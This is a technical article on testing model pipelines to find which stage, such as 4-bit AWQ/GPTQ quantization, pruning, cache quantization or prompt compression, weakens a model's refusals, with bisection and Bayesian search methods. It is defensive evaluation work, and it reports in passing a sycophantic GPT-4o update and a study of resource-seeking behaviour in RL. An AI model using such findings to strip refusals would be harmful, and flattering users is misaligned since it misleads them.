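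The number of bits is a better guide, but mainly at the extremes. Changes in refusal are usually small at 8 bits and larger at 2 or 3. At 4 bits, results for the same model range from a collapse in refusals to an increase. In Li and colleagues' test, for instance, Llama 3.2 1B lost 5 refusals and gained 16, a net increase of 11 points.

| Llama 3.2 1B in 4 bits | Tested by | Change in refusal rate (points) |
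|---|---|---|
| AWQ | Kadadekar | −61.8 |
| GPTQ | Kadadekar | −68.2 |
| GGUF, Q4_K_M | Kadadekar | 2.7 or less in either direction |
| NF4 | Abbas and colleagues | −0.4 |
| NF4 | Li and colleagues | +11 |

Only AWQ and GPTQ use calibration data, which may explain why Llama 3.2 3B lost over 20 points of refusal with each method in Kadadekar's study. Kaya tested both methods on the same model and found that compliance with jailbreaks did not change significantly with AWQ and fell by 5.2 points with GPTQ. The two studies used different software and prompts, so they can't show whether the calibration data was responsible.

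Rounding adds a small error to each weight. In the main experiment, Kaya shuffled these errors within each group of weights, or replaced them with random noise of the same size, and added the result to the original weights. Across six such versions of each model, the changes in compliance averaged close to zero. Doubling the real errors made the original shift larger, and reversing their sign tended to reverse it. The direction of the shift therefore depended on the pattern of the errors as well as their size, which would explain why two 4-bit copies of one model can behave so differently.

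The choice of judge adds to the disagreement. Abbas and colleagues' keyword detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4-bit precision. By their corrected estimate, 2.6 of those points were new harmful answers, 1.0 were responses that were neither refusals nor harmful, and 1.1 were refusals that the detector missed. An earlier version of the detector had missed many of one model family's refusals because the models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe.

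A changed response to one prompt is weak evidence that a stage weakened the model's refusals. Kaya's 8-bit versions complied at almost the same rate as the originals, even though the label changed on 3–10% of prompts.

Batching can add to this instability when a server also rounds activations to 8 bits, as the LLM.int8() method does. Abbas and colleagues shuffled 520 prompts to change which ones shared a batch. For SmolLM2 1.7B, 35 labels changed at 8 bits and only one at 16 bits. The refusal rate hardly moved because changes toward and away from refusal nearly cancelled out.

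### Pruning

To test pruning, Li and colleagues set the smallest 10% or 20% of weights to zero in six models and reported that up to 14 of 100 prompts went from refusal to compliance. They concluded that pruning removes small weights that refusals depend on. But they did not subtract the prompts that went from compliance to refusal, which can also be counted from their figures. The table subtracts them for 20% pruning.

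| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 5 | −2 |

None of these net changes is clearly more than chance. Even for Qwen2.5 7B, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.18. The detector was also crude. It counted any response containing a word such as "dangerous" or "harmful" as a refusal, so a compliant answer with such a warning would count. This is weak evidence that light pruning lowers refusal rates, and it supports few conclusions about heavier pruning, such as removing half the weights or whole layers.

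### Compressing the prompt instead of the model

Context compression changes the model's input but not its weights. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, an encoder turned each request into a short series of vectors, which the model received instead of the text. Of the two encoders tested, ICAE always produces the same number of vectors, while ARC produces more for longer inputs. The table shows refusal rates on 156 harmful prompts.

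| Model | Encoder | Refusals, plain text | Refusals, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

The encoders learn to preserve a text's meaning, and nothing in that training rewards them for preserving refusals. In the experiments, harmful requests normally shifted the model's activations along its refusal direction. After ICAE compression, the same requests produced activations like those for requests the model answers.

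The model could still refuse if it received a stronger signal. The researchers compressed each request with and without a note that it violated safety guidelines, then averaged the differences between the two versions. Adding this average to harmful-looking parts of the compressed prompts raised Mistral 7B v0.2's refusals on AdvBench from 20.4% to as much as 81.2%, compared with 62.7% for plain text.

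The experiment was deliberately extreme, because most context-compression systems compress a long document and leave the user's question as text. The ARC encoders also received extra training on a dialogue dataset, which may partly explain their results.

A team can test this stage by switching compression off. If the system compresses only long inputs, the team must put its test prompts inside long inputs for them to reach the encoder.

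### Which settings need their own test

Every AWQ or GPTQ version should get its own refusal test, as should any other version at 4 bits or below. A version should be tested again if the group size, calibration data or quantization software changes, because that changes the pattern of rounding errors even if the version is still labeled "4-bit". Heavy pruning and prompt compression should have separate tests too. GGUF versions with 5 to 8 bits can wait until the more suspicious stages have passed their tests.

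The invented company could also make an 8-bit version of the pruned student as a control. If it refuses about as many harmful prompts as the unquantized student, the 4-bit rounding is a more likely cause of the weakened refusals than the conversion software or the new file format.

A good quality score doesn't justify skipping these tests. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures. In every pair, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others, so no single quality cutoff would work for all the models.

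A quality check can also miss changes in refusal. When Kaya added the rounding errors to Llama 3.2 3B at half strength, the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, but its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Cache quantization can instead weaken refusals. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 3%.

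Skipping the safety tests would save little compute anyway. Kadadekar's took about 35 hours of GPU time for all 51 versions, or roughly 40 minutes per version.

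## Searching for the stage where refusal fails

The evidence on stage types suggests where to look first, but a team still has to test its own versions. Bisection does this with few tests, but it needs an earlier version that passes the refusal test and a later one that fails it.

Each version has the number of the last stage applied to it, so in the invented pipeline version 0 is the starting model and version 8 is the deployed system. The search keeps two markers, left and right.

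1. Set left to 0 and right to 8, and check that version 0 passes and version 8 fails.
2. If the markers are next to each other, stop. The stage that produced the right-hand version is the answer.
3. Otherwise, test the version halfway between them, rounding down if necessary.
4. If it passes, move the left marker there. If it fails, move the right marker there. Go back to step 2.

At every point in the search, the left version passes and the right version fails. This is an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout a procedure.

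The company's threshold is 86%, and 85% would give the same results here.

| Test | Version | Refusal rate | Result | Left marker | Right marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 91% | pass | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 70% | fail | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 90% | pass | 5 | 6 |

After three tests, the search stops at stage 6, the 4-bit weight quantization.

### What the search guarantees

Binary search also works on unsorted data. The general version by the computer scientists Netty van Gasteren and Wim Feijen needs only a relation that holds between the two ends of the range and, wherever the search cuts the range, still holds between the ends of at least one of the two parts. The blog post *a survey of binary search* explains that they considered it a serious teaching mistake to compare the method to finding a word in a dictionary, as teachers often do, because the words in a dictionary are in order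 and the method doesn't require that.

For a pipeline, the relation is "the left version passes and the right version fails". Suppose it holds for two versions, and the team tests any version between them. If that version passes, it replaces the left version, and if it fails, it replaces the right one. The relation therefore still holds after every test, however the refusal rates vary in between. Each test also narrows the gap, so the search must end with two neighbouring versions, the earlier passing and the later failing.

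This proof doesn't assume that the pipeline is monotone. In a monotone pipeline there is only one step from pass to fail, so the search finds it. Otherwise there may be several, and the search may return one that is neither the first nor the largest. This invented sequence has two:

| Version | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 96% | 95% | 74% | 92% | 91% | 90% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
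| Result | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The search again tests versions 4, 6 and 5 and returns stage 6, where refusals fell by 9 points. It never tests version 2, so it misses the 21-point fall at stage 2. If the team had started with version 2, perhaps because it suspected preference training, it would have tested version 1 next and stopped at stage 2.

The OLMo 3 versions show that refusals can also weaken and recover in a real pipeline. Software can break and recover too. Couder (2009) notes in *Fighting regressions with git bisect* that a program's history of commits, or recorded changes, may contain more than one "first bad commit". Git's method for choosing the next commit to test nevertheless assumes that there is only one and that every commit is equally likely to be it.

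### When to test every version instead

With eight saved versions, bisection saves little. It needs five measurements, including the two ends, while testing everything needs nine. At 400 prompts per measurement, testing everything takes 1,600 more responses, but it gives the company the refusal rate at every stage. That would reveal a fall and recovery like the one at stages 2 and 3, and would show whether refusals dropped suddenly or declined gradually over several stages.

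*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) took this approach with a different behaviour, seeking things like resources as a means to other goals. It tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, 13 of them from partway through reinforcement learning, between steps 50 and 1375. Each version did the same 76 tasks. That required only 1,216 responses, so a search would have saved little work and missed most of the points on the curve.

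Bisection is more useful when a training run has left hundreds of saved versions. Finding the first version with weaker refusals among 500 takes nine tests, or 3,600 responses, while testing all of them takes 200,000. research!rsc's *Hash-Based Bisect Debugging in Compilers and Runtimes* (2024) shows the same saving in the Go programming language's history. With 1,360 changes left to search, Git needed 11 more tests to find the one responsible.

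A compromise is to test nine evenly spaced versions out of the 500 first, then bisect the interval of about 50 where refusal starts to fail. That takes about 15 tests, compared with nine for bisection alone. It would reveal a long dip elsewhere in the run, though it could still miss a short one.

Bisection also saves compute when each version needs its own build before testing. Suppose a team wants to know which of 200 fine-tuning checkpoints first fails after quantization. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that quantizing and calibrating one released model took 8 GPU-hours. At that rate, preparing all 200 checkpoints would take 1,600 GPU-hours, while preparing the eight needed for bisection would take 64.

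### When a result may be wrong

Ordinary bisection never returns to a part of the range it has discarded, so one wrong result can make the search fail. If each result had a 5% chance of being wrong, a search with three tests would avoid any error 86% of the time (0.95³), and one with nine tests only 63%. The actual risk of error comes mostly from versions close to the threshold.

A quick retest of the final two versions on fresh prompts catches many of these errors. Suppose the pipeline is monotone and the search misjudges only one version. If that version was marked as a fail but should have passed, every earlier version also passes, so the left marker moves up until it sits just before the misjudged version. If it was marked as a pass but should have failed, every later version also fails, so the right marker moves down until it sits just after the misjudged version. Either way, the misjudged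 version is one of the final two, and the retest will usually expose the error.

Another common remedy is to repeat the test. In the Go search, research!rsc ran an unreliable test five times on each version and marked the version as failing if any run failed. That rule works for a program that should never fail, but it would not work for refusals, because even a good model answers a few harmful prompts.

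### Bayesian bisection with git bayesect

*Git Bayesect* (2026) describes a tool that replaces the two markers with probabilities. One of its motivating examples is a machine-learning pipeline that used to pass an evaluation 95% of the time and now passes 75%. The tool gives each commit a probability of having introduced the change and updates all the probabilities after every test.

The worked example has four suspect commits, numbered from 0 (newest) to 3 (oldest), with equal weights. A test fails 20% of the time before the change and 80% of the time after it. The programmer tests commit 2 once and sees a failure. That failure had an 80% chance if commit 2 or 3 introduced the change, because commit 2 would already have the new behaviour, and a 20% chance if commit 0 or 1 introduced it. The tool multiplies each commit's weight by the matching chance, then rescales the results so they add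 up to 1.

| Commit | Weight before | Chance of this failure | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (newest) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 3 (oldest) | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

Ordinary bisection would have discarded commits 0 and 1 after that failure. Here they keep some weight, and a later pass on commit 2 would bring all four back to 0.25.

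To choose the next test, the tool uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the weights are:

entropy = −Σ weight × log₂(weight)

Four equal weights have an entropy of 2 bits, and the updated weights have 1.72. For each possible test, the tool calculates the entropy after a pass and after a failure, then averages the two by the probability of each result. Testing commit 3 next would leave an average of 1.45 bits, compared with 1.54 for repeating commit 2 and 1.62 for commit 1. Testing commit 0, the newest, would leave the entropy at 1.72 because that commit certainly has the new behaviour. The tool therefore picks commit 3, which separates the two leading suspects.

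A simpler rule, splitting the total weight as evenly as possible, gives the same choice here. The entropy rule does better when one result is more informative than the other. For instance, if a failure never happens before the change, one failure proves that the change has already occurred, while a pass only makes that less likely. The tool looks only one test ahead, so its choices are not always the best. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and a failure rate of zero before the change and 90% after it, the tool starts with the oldest commit, although starting with the middle one leaves less uncertainty after two tests.

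### Unknown refusal rates

A team rarely knows the exact rates before and after the change, so the tool uses Beta distributions, which describe how plausible each possible rate is. A Beta distribution's two parameters work like counts of past results. Beta(8, 2), for example, is like having already seen eight failures and two passes, with an average failure rate of 80%.

For each suspect, the tool divides the observations into those made before the supposed change and those made after it. It then calculates how well a single unknown rate explains each group. If the team starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally plausible, a group with *a* refusals and *b* compliant answers gets a score of

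a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

where *a*! means 1 × 2 × … × *a*, and 0! is 1.

Suppose an early version refuses all four prompts, a middle version refuses one, and a late version refuses none. Two stages are suspected, one before the middle version and one after it.

- If the earlier stage is at fault, the groups are 4 refusals with 0 compliant answers, and 1 with 7. The scores are 1/5 and 1/72, and their product is 1/360.
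- If the later stage is at fault, the groups are 5 refusals with 3 compliant answers, and 0 with 4. The scores are 1/504 and 1/5, and their product is 1/2,520.

The first product is seven times the second, so if the stages began with equal weights, the earlier one now has 87.5% of the weight. This took twelve responses and didn't require estimating a refusal rate first.

### Where its assumptions fail for models

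*Git Bayesect* lists the tool's assumptions that there is a single change, that the results on each side of it are independent and share one rate, and that the user knows an old commit with the original behaviour. The tool also assumes that every commit takes the same effort to test, that tests run one after another, and that looking one step ahead is good enough.

Assuming a single refusal rate on each side of the change causes trouble in the invented pipeline, where the rate slips from 96% to 90% before quantization lowers it to 70%. Suppose the company sets the tool's expected rates to 96% before the change and 70% after it, then enters 400 responses from one version. If that version refused 344 prompts (86%), the calculated odds are about 65 to 1 that the change has already happened. If it refused 352 (88%), they are nearly 2 million to 1 that it hasn't. The odds reverse even though the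 two results are almost the same and neither matches an expected rate.

It is safer to enter one pass or fail result per version, with an estimate of how often such a result is wrong. An undecided result then barely changes the weights, and the team can add prompts or test a neighbouring version without having discarded either side.

### Google's Flake Aware Culprit Finding

Google uses a similar method on its own code. Its system runs many tests only at intervals, so when one fails, any of several recent changes may be responsible. Some tests are "flaky", meaning they sometimes fail when nothing is wrong. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that estimates each test's false-failure rate and allows for the possibility that no change is at fault.

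The method assumes that a test can fail by mistake but never pass by mistake. Suppose there are four suspected changes, ordered from oldest to newest, and a fifth possibility that none of them caused the problem. Each possibility starts at 20%, and a version that should pass the test fails it 20% of the time. If the version after the second change passes, the first two changes are ruled out and the other three possibilities rise to 33% each. If it fails, the first two changes rise to 38% each and the other three possibilities fall to 8% each.

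Henderson and colleagues compared five variants of this method with five variants of ordinary bisection, which ran each test one, two, four, six or eight times per version. About 60% of the 13,600 test failures they used had a real culprit. Every Bayesian variant was more accurate overall than every bisection variant.

Where a culprit existed, the full Bayesian method scored only slightly higher than bisection with one run, at about 97.5% versus 96.1%. Its advantage was much larger on false alarms. Bisection with one run used the fewest test runs overall, followed by the full Bayesian method. When there was a real culprit, bisection with one or two runs needed fewer test runs than any Bayesian variant.

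The comparison may slightly favour the Bayesian method, because the correct answers came from Google's production system, which uses that method. However, Google also checked those answers with many reruns.

A refusal test can pass by mistake as well as fail by mistake, so Google's update rule would need to be changed, but the "no culprit" possibility still applies. About 40% of the failures in the study were false alarms, and a team can guard against needless searches by first measuring the starting model and the deployed system again.

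### Many prompts on few versions

Both Bayesian tools suit programs where each test run gives one uncertain pass or fail, so it makes sense to switch between versions and return to earlier ones for more runs. A language model, however, can answer hundreds of prompts once loaded, while building another version may take hours.

In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a study of code-completion models, supervised fine-tuning runs took about an hour on average on eight GPUs, and testing one model on one benchmark took about eight minutes on the same kind of hardware. If 400 prompts also took eight minutes, a team could run 1,600 prompts in about half the time needed to train another version. Most teams should therefore test each version thoroughly once and use ordinary bisection. Bayesian bisection makes more sense when there are hundreds of saved checkpoints, or when people have to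 label the responses and each label is expensive.

Testing more prompts can't correct for differences between rebuilt versions, so a retrained version still needs a second or third copy trained with another random seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained in the same way can have different weaknesses. Each copy takes more compute. In that paper, fine-tuning and preference training took 66 GPU-hours for one model with a billion parameters.

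### Using what is known about each stage

Halving the range is the best strategy when every stage is equally likely to have weakened the refusals. If some stages are more likely than others, it is better to place the first test so that the stages on each side of it hold about half the total probability.

*BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 8,172 bug reports from the compiler GCC, the Linux kernel and the database MariaDB. On average, half the bugs came from the most recent 0.69% of the project's history. The method weights commits by the positions of past bugs, chooses tests that divide the weight evenly, and returns to ordinary halving after four to seven tests. In simulated searches for later bugs, it reduced the average number of tests from 17.12 to 12.73.

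The weights can also lengthen the search. For one GCC bug that was reported in 2020 but dated from 2013, the first six tests were all on recent versions and all failed, and the search took 21 tests instead of 17.

No comparable record seems to exist for model pipelines, but studies of particular stage types can supply rough estimates. If exactly one stage is at fault, a stage's weight is proportional to

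*p* / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance that a stage of this kind weakens refusals. This follows from multiplying the chance that one stage is at fault by the chances that all the others are not.

Suppose the company quantized its model with AWQ. Kadadekar found that seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were "hidden dangers", but none of the 16 GGUF versions with 5 to 8 bits were. Adding one imaginary case of each outcome avoids estimates of exactly 0 or 1. This gives 8/13, or 62%, for AWQ and 1/18, or 6%, for those GGUF versions. For narrow fine-tuning, applying the same correction to Cao and colleagues' 3 cases in 48 gives 8%. The other estimates in the table are guesses.

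| Stage | Estimated chance of weakening refusals | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain fine-tuning | 8% | 3% |
| 2. Preference training | 30% | 13% |
| 3. Distillation | 40% | 20% |
| 4. Task fine-tuning | 8% | 3% |
| 5. Pruning | 10% | 3% |
| 6. 4-bit weight quantization | 62% | 48% |
| 7. Cache quantization | 20% | 7% |
| 8. New serving template | 10% | 3% |

Stages 1 to 5 hold 41% of the weight and stages 6 to 8 hold 59%, the most even split available. The company therefore tests version 5 first, and it passes. Version 6 fails, so the search ends after two tests. With one of those GGUF versions, quantization would have little weight, and the company would test version 3 first.

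Weighting the search saves few tests in such a short pipeline. If the weights are right, the search takes about 2.6 tests on average instead of three, but it takes four if the fault is in stage 4 or 5. In a monotone pipeline, bad estimates add tests but don't change the answer. When refusals fall more than once, the estimates can also affect which fall the search finds, so they don't replace testing every saved version.

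### When versions cost different amounts

The stages of one pipeline can require very different amounts of compute. For the model in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, supervised fine-tuning took about 17,205 GPU-hours, reinforcement learning 763 and quantization 8. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which used small adapters, reinforcement learning took the most compute. It ran for about 80 hours on two to four GPUs, while supervised fine-tuning took about 11 hours and DPO about 33 on one GPU.

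A team should start with the versions it has on disk and those it can recreate in minutes. If the company had kept only the starting model, version 4 and the deployed system, it would test version 4 first. Version 4 passes, which rules out the first four stages if the pipeline is monotone. The company could then recreate the pruned and quantized versions without training.

If version 4 had failed, the company would have to retrain the missing versions, and it should test each one as soon as it is ready and stop at the first failure, instead of halving. The stages must be trained in order, so building version 2 produces version 1 on the way. Starting at the midpoint therefore never saves training and can waste it. With the training times in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, a fault in supervised fine-tuning would show up after 11 hours, and building the DPO version before testing anything would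 add 33 more.

For less obvious cases, the team can divide the entropy that each test should remove by the time the test takes. With the weights in the table and reliable results, testing version 2 would remove 0.62 bits and testing version 6 would remove 0.49. If version 2 needs 40 GPU-hours of retraining and version 6 needs 40 minutes of testing, version 6 gives almost 50 times as much information per hour. Git bayesect doesn't account for differences in test time, so the team would have to make this adjustment itself.

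Saving intermediate checkpoints matters most for long reinforcement learning runs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2 extended its best run by three weeks on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The extension used about 113,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $226,000 at the report's price of $2 per GPU-hour. A team that kept only the final weights of such a run would have to pay much of that again to find out when refusals began to fail.

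## When no single stage is to blame

In the invented pipeline, the search ended at stage 6, weight quantization. Prefix tests alone can't show whether quantization would have done the same damage to a model with a different history.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose that each of six stages lowers the refusal rate by 3 percentage points:

| Version | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
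| Refusal rate | 96% | 93% | 90% | 87% | 84% | 81% | 78% |

With a threshold of 86%, version 4 is the first to fail, but stage 4 did no more harm than any other stage. If the losses add, undoing stage 4 would raise the final model to only 81%, which still fails. The team would have to undo three stages for the model to pass.

It would also be hard for a search to single out stage 4. With 400 prompts, versions 3 and 4 both fall in the undecided band, so stages 3, 4 and 5 would all remain candidates. Several undecided results in a row are a sign of gradual loss. A team should therefore report how much of the total fall happened at the stage it found. Here that is 3 of 18 points, compared with 20 of 26 at stage 6 in the company's pipeline. Detecting a step as small as a fall from 90% to 87%, with the usual 80% power, takes about 1,800 separate prompts per version.

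Repeated fine-tuning is a likely cause when refusals weaken gradually. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on a series of harmless tasks, such as writing code and summarizing German text, and warns that each further round can compound the damage. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that existing defences protect a model during one round of fine-tuning but don't address the loss that accumulates over several.

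Habits can also build up when one model's outputs become training data for the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins increasingly often. Much of the increase came from a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The habit spread to responses without that personality, and OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. By then, leaving out the original reward would not have removed the habit entirely.

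Several separate faults can also look like one gradual decline. In spring 2026, users complained that the coding tool Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to write less. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A team that sees refusals slowly decline across all its traffic should first check whether every user was getting the same system.

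### Two stages that fail only together

To find out whether quantization acted alone, the company can build the final system with and without each of two suspected stages, task fine-tuning (stage 4) and quantization (stage 6). It saved a copy of the student model before stage 4, so none of the four resulting systems needs further training.

| | Stage 6 left out | Stage 6 kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage 4 left out** | 92% | 89% |
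| **Stage 4 kept** | 90% | 70% |

Task fine-tuning alone lowers the rate by 2 points, and quantization alone lowers it by 3. If the effects simply added, the two stages together would lower it by 5, to 87%. They actually lower it by 22. The interaction is the difference:

(70 − 92) − (90 − 92) − (89 − 92) = −17 points

So most of the damage occurs only when both stages are applied. Perhaps fine-tuning left the model still refusing but closer to complying, and the rounding errors then made it comply.

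Bisection correctly identified quantization as the stage where refusals failed, but a reader could easily conclude that quantization alone was to blame. The same quantization does little harm to a student model without the task fine-tuning. The company can fix the system by changing either the fine-tuning or the quantization. Keeping only one of these stages gives 89% or 90%, both above the 86% threshold, so the choice depends on which is easier to change.

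Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because each one combines four rates, whose random errors add up. With 400 separate prompts per system, the 95% margin is about ±7 points for the interaction, compared with about ±4 for the difference between the two systems without quantization. An interaction of 17 points is clear, but one of 5 could easily be chance. If the interaction is the main finding, the company should also repeat the task fine-tuning with another random seed, since the retrained model might react differently to quantization.

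Rates near 100% can also produce an apparent interaction, because they have little room to rise. A common check is to add the effects as log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), instead of percentage points. Here, adding log-odds predicts 86% with both stages, close to the 87% from simple addition, so the 100% limit doesn't explain the fall to 70%.

Something similar may have happened to GPT-4o. An update in April 2025 made it markedly more sycophantic, or too eager to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one update. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Neither this case nor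 the Claude Code one involved refusals, and neither company published a two-by-two test, so the size of any interaction is unknown.

### Dividing the loss between stages

A manager may still want to know how much of the 22-point fall to charge to each stage. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, give an answer. The method adds the stages one at a time in every possible order and averages each stage's effect:

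| Order of adding | Effect of stage 4 | Effect of stage 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 4, then stage 6 | −2 | −20 |
| Stage 6, then stage 4 | −19 | −3 |
| Average | −10.5 | −11.5 |

The shares always add up to the total, which simpler measures don't guarantee. The stages' effects when each acts alone add up to −5, while omitting each stage in turn suggests effects of −19 and −20, which add up to −39. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem in finding which of an AI agent's actions caused it to fail. In a simulation where a bad outcome required two particular steps to go wrong, its Shapley method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant step almost nothing. The sum was close to the correct total of 0.91, whereas measuring one step at a time overcounted.

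The shares do not predict the effect of a repair, since removing quantization from the final system restores 20 points, not 11.5. They also don't show which stage someone did badly, because an ordinary fine-tuning run and an ordinary quantization can each be fine on its own. The 1-point gap between the shares means little. With two stages, it always equals the gap between the effects each stage has alone, and that gap is well within the margin of error here.

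The shares also depend on how the team divides the pipeline into stages. Suppose a failure happens only when fine-tuning and quantization are both present, so each gets half the blame. If the team then counts the two halves of fine-tuning as separate stages, and the failure needs both, each of the three stages gets a third. Quantization's share falls from a half to a third even though the model hasn't changed. The four rates in the two-by-two table are more useful than the shares for choosing a repair.

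The number of systems to build doubles with every stage added to the analysis:

| Stages | Every combination | All single stages and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 37 |

The last column includes the system with none of the stages. It is enough to estimate how each pair of stages interacts, but not how three or more interact.

To avoid building every combination, Shah samples random orders of the stages and averages over them. With eight stages, each order takes up to seven new systems besides the starting model and the deployed one, so 20 orders could take 140 new systems. Most would need training if the first three stages are among the eight. The company could instead keep the student saved after stage 3 fixed and test every combination of stages 4 to 8, which would take 32 systems and 12,800 responses but no training.

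### Finding a set of stages that is enough to fail

Compiler engineers often need to find only a set of changes that is enough to cause the failure, which takes fewer tests. On research!rsc, the programmer Russ Cox gives the example of a ten-function program that fails only when the compiler optimizes both cos and sin.

The engineer can find the functions responsible by varying how many are optimized, counting from the start of the list. The test passes with the first five optimized, fails with the first seven, and passes with the first six, so the seventh, sin, must be involved. The engineer then keeps sin optimized and searches the six before it, which shows that cos is also needed for the failure. A last test shows that add is not.

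Cutting the list in half and throwing one half away doesn't work. The test passes when the compiler optimizes only the first five functions, so an engineer looking for a single cause might discard them. But cos is among those five. If the engineer discards them, the compiler never optimizes cos again, so every later test passes and the search can't find the bug.

Bisecting a model pipeline by its prefixes doesn't lose the failure this way, because each version includes all the earlier stages. But it stops after finding the equivalent of sin. To find the equivalent of cos, a team has to search again among the earlier stages while keeping quantization in place.

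Cox calls the general procedure bisect-reduce. It works with a list of suspects and a list of items that stay switched on, which is empty at the start:

1. If the system already fails with only the switched-on items, none of the suspects is needed, so return nothing.
2. If there is only one suspect, return it.
3. Otherwise, split the suspects into a left half and a right half.
4. Apply the whole procedure to the left half, with the entire right half also switched on.
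5. Apply it to the right half, with only what step 4 returned from the left half also switched on.
6. Return the results of both halves together.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. Cox found that the algorithm in a well-known 1999 paper by Andreas Zeller keeps the whole left half switched on there. If two pairs of changes can each cause the failure, that algorithm may return one change from each pair, and those two might not cause the failure together.

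For a model, switching a stage on means including it when building the system. The company keeps the student from stage 3 fixed and treats stages 4 to 8 as possible causes. The new rates in this table are also invented.

| Stages applied | Refusal rate | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 70% | fail | There is a failure to explain |
| None | 93% | pass | At least one suspect is needed |
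| 6, 7, 8 | 90% | pass | 4 or 5 is needed |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 89% | pass | 4 is needed |
| 4, 6, 7, 8 | 71% | fail | 5 is not needed |
| 4 | 91% | pass | 6, 7 or 8 is needed |
| 4, 7, 8 | 91% | pass | 6 is needed |
| 4, 6 | 71% | fail | 7 and 8 are not needed |

The procedure returns stages 4 and 6 after testing eight of the 32 possible systems. One of these systems refused 356 of 400 prompts (89%), two short of a pass, so the company has to extend that test to 1,600 prompts before continuing.

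Wrong test results can make the procedure pick out something unrelated to the failure. It once pointed Cox and his colleagues to a simple, correct loop in a cryptography package because their test sometimes failed at random. Their tool now runs every test twice by default and stops if the results disagree.

If adding a stage never strengthens refusals, the returned set is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one stage from it makes the system pass. Other failing sets may still exist. In Cox's example, optimizing tan alone might also cause a failure, and a search that returned cos and sin would miss it. A longer version of the procedure tests each half alone before combining them, so it always finds a single culprit when one exists.

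The procedure handles gradual loss badly because it uses only pass and fail. In the earlier example with six equal losses, any four stages are enough to bring the rate below 86%. Bisect-reduce would return stages 3 to 6 only because of the order in which it tries them. A team that fixed those four and left stages 1 and 2 alone would be basing its choice on that order, even though all six stages contributed equally.

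Cox reports that most bugs have a single cause. But when Go's developers changed how loops handle their variables, they found a few programs that failed only when the change applied to both loops in a particular pair.

### A later stage that repairs an earlier loss

Stages can also offset each other. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model fail, safety training repairs it, and quantization undoes the repair. Bisect-reduce would return only the fine-tuning, because applying that stage alone to the starting model already makes it fail. That result is correct, but the company wouldn't learn from it that removing quantization would also solve the problem.

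In real pipelines, a later stage can repair a weakness left by an earlier one. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tested how examples of a model helping with harmless requests affect its answers to harmful ones. The SFT version of OLMo 3.1 32B became more likely to comply with harmful requests as the number of these examples grew. After DPO the effect was no longer detectable, and reinforcement learning then lowered compliance further. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, by contrast, DPO made unsafe answers more common in the smaller OLMo 3 models. The models and prompts differ, but the two results suggest that a preference stage might repair one weakness while creating another.

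A team that tests only the deployed model will not see a loss of refusals that a later stage has repaired. The loss may come back if the team shortens that later stage or changes its data. An unrelated change can also hide a fault. While Anthropic was investigating the deletion bug in Claude Code, a change in how the tool displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions and made it harder to reproduce.

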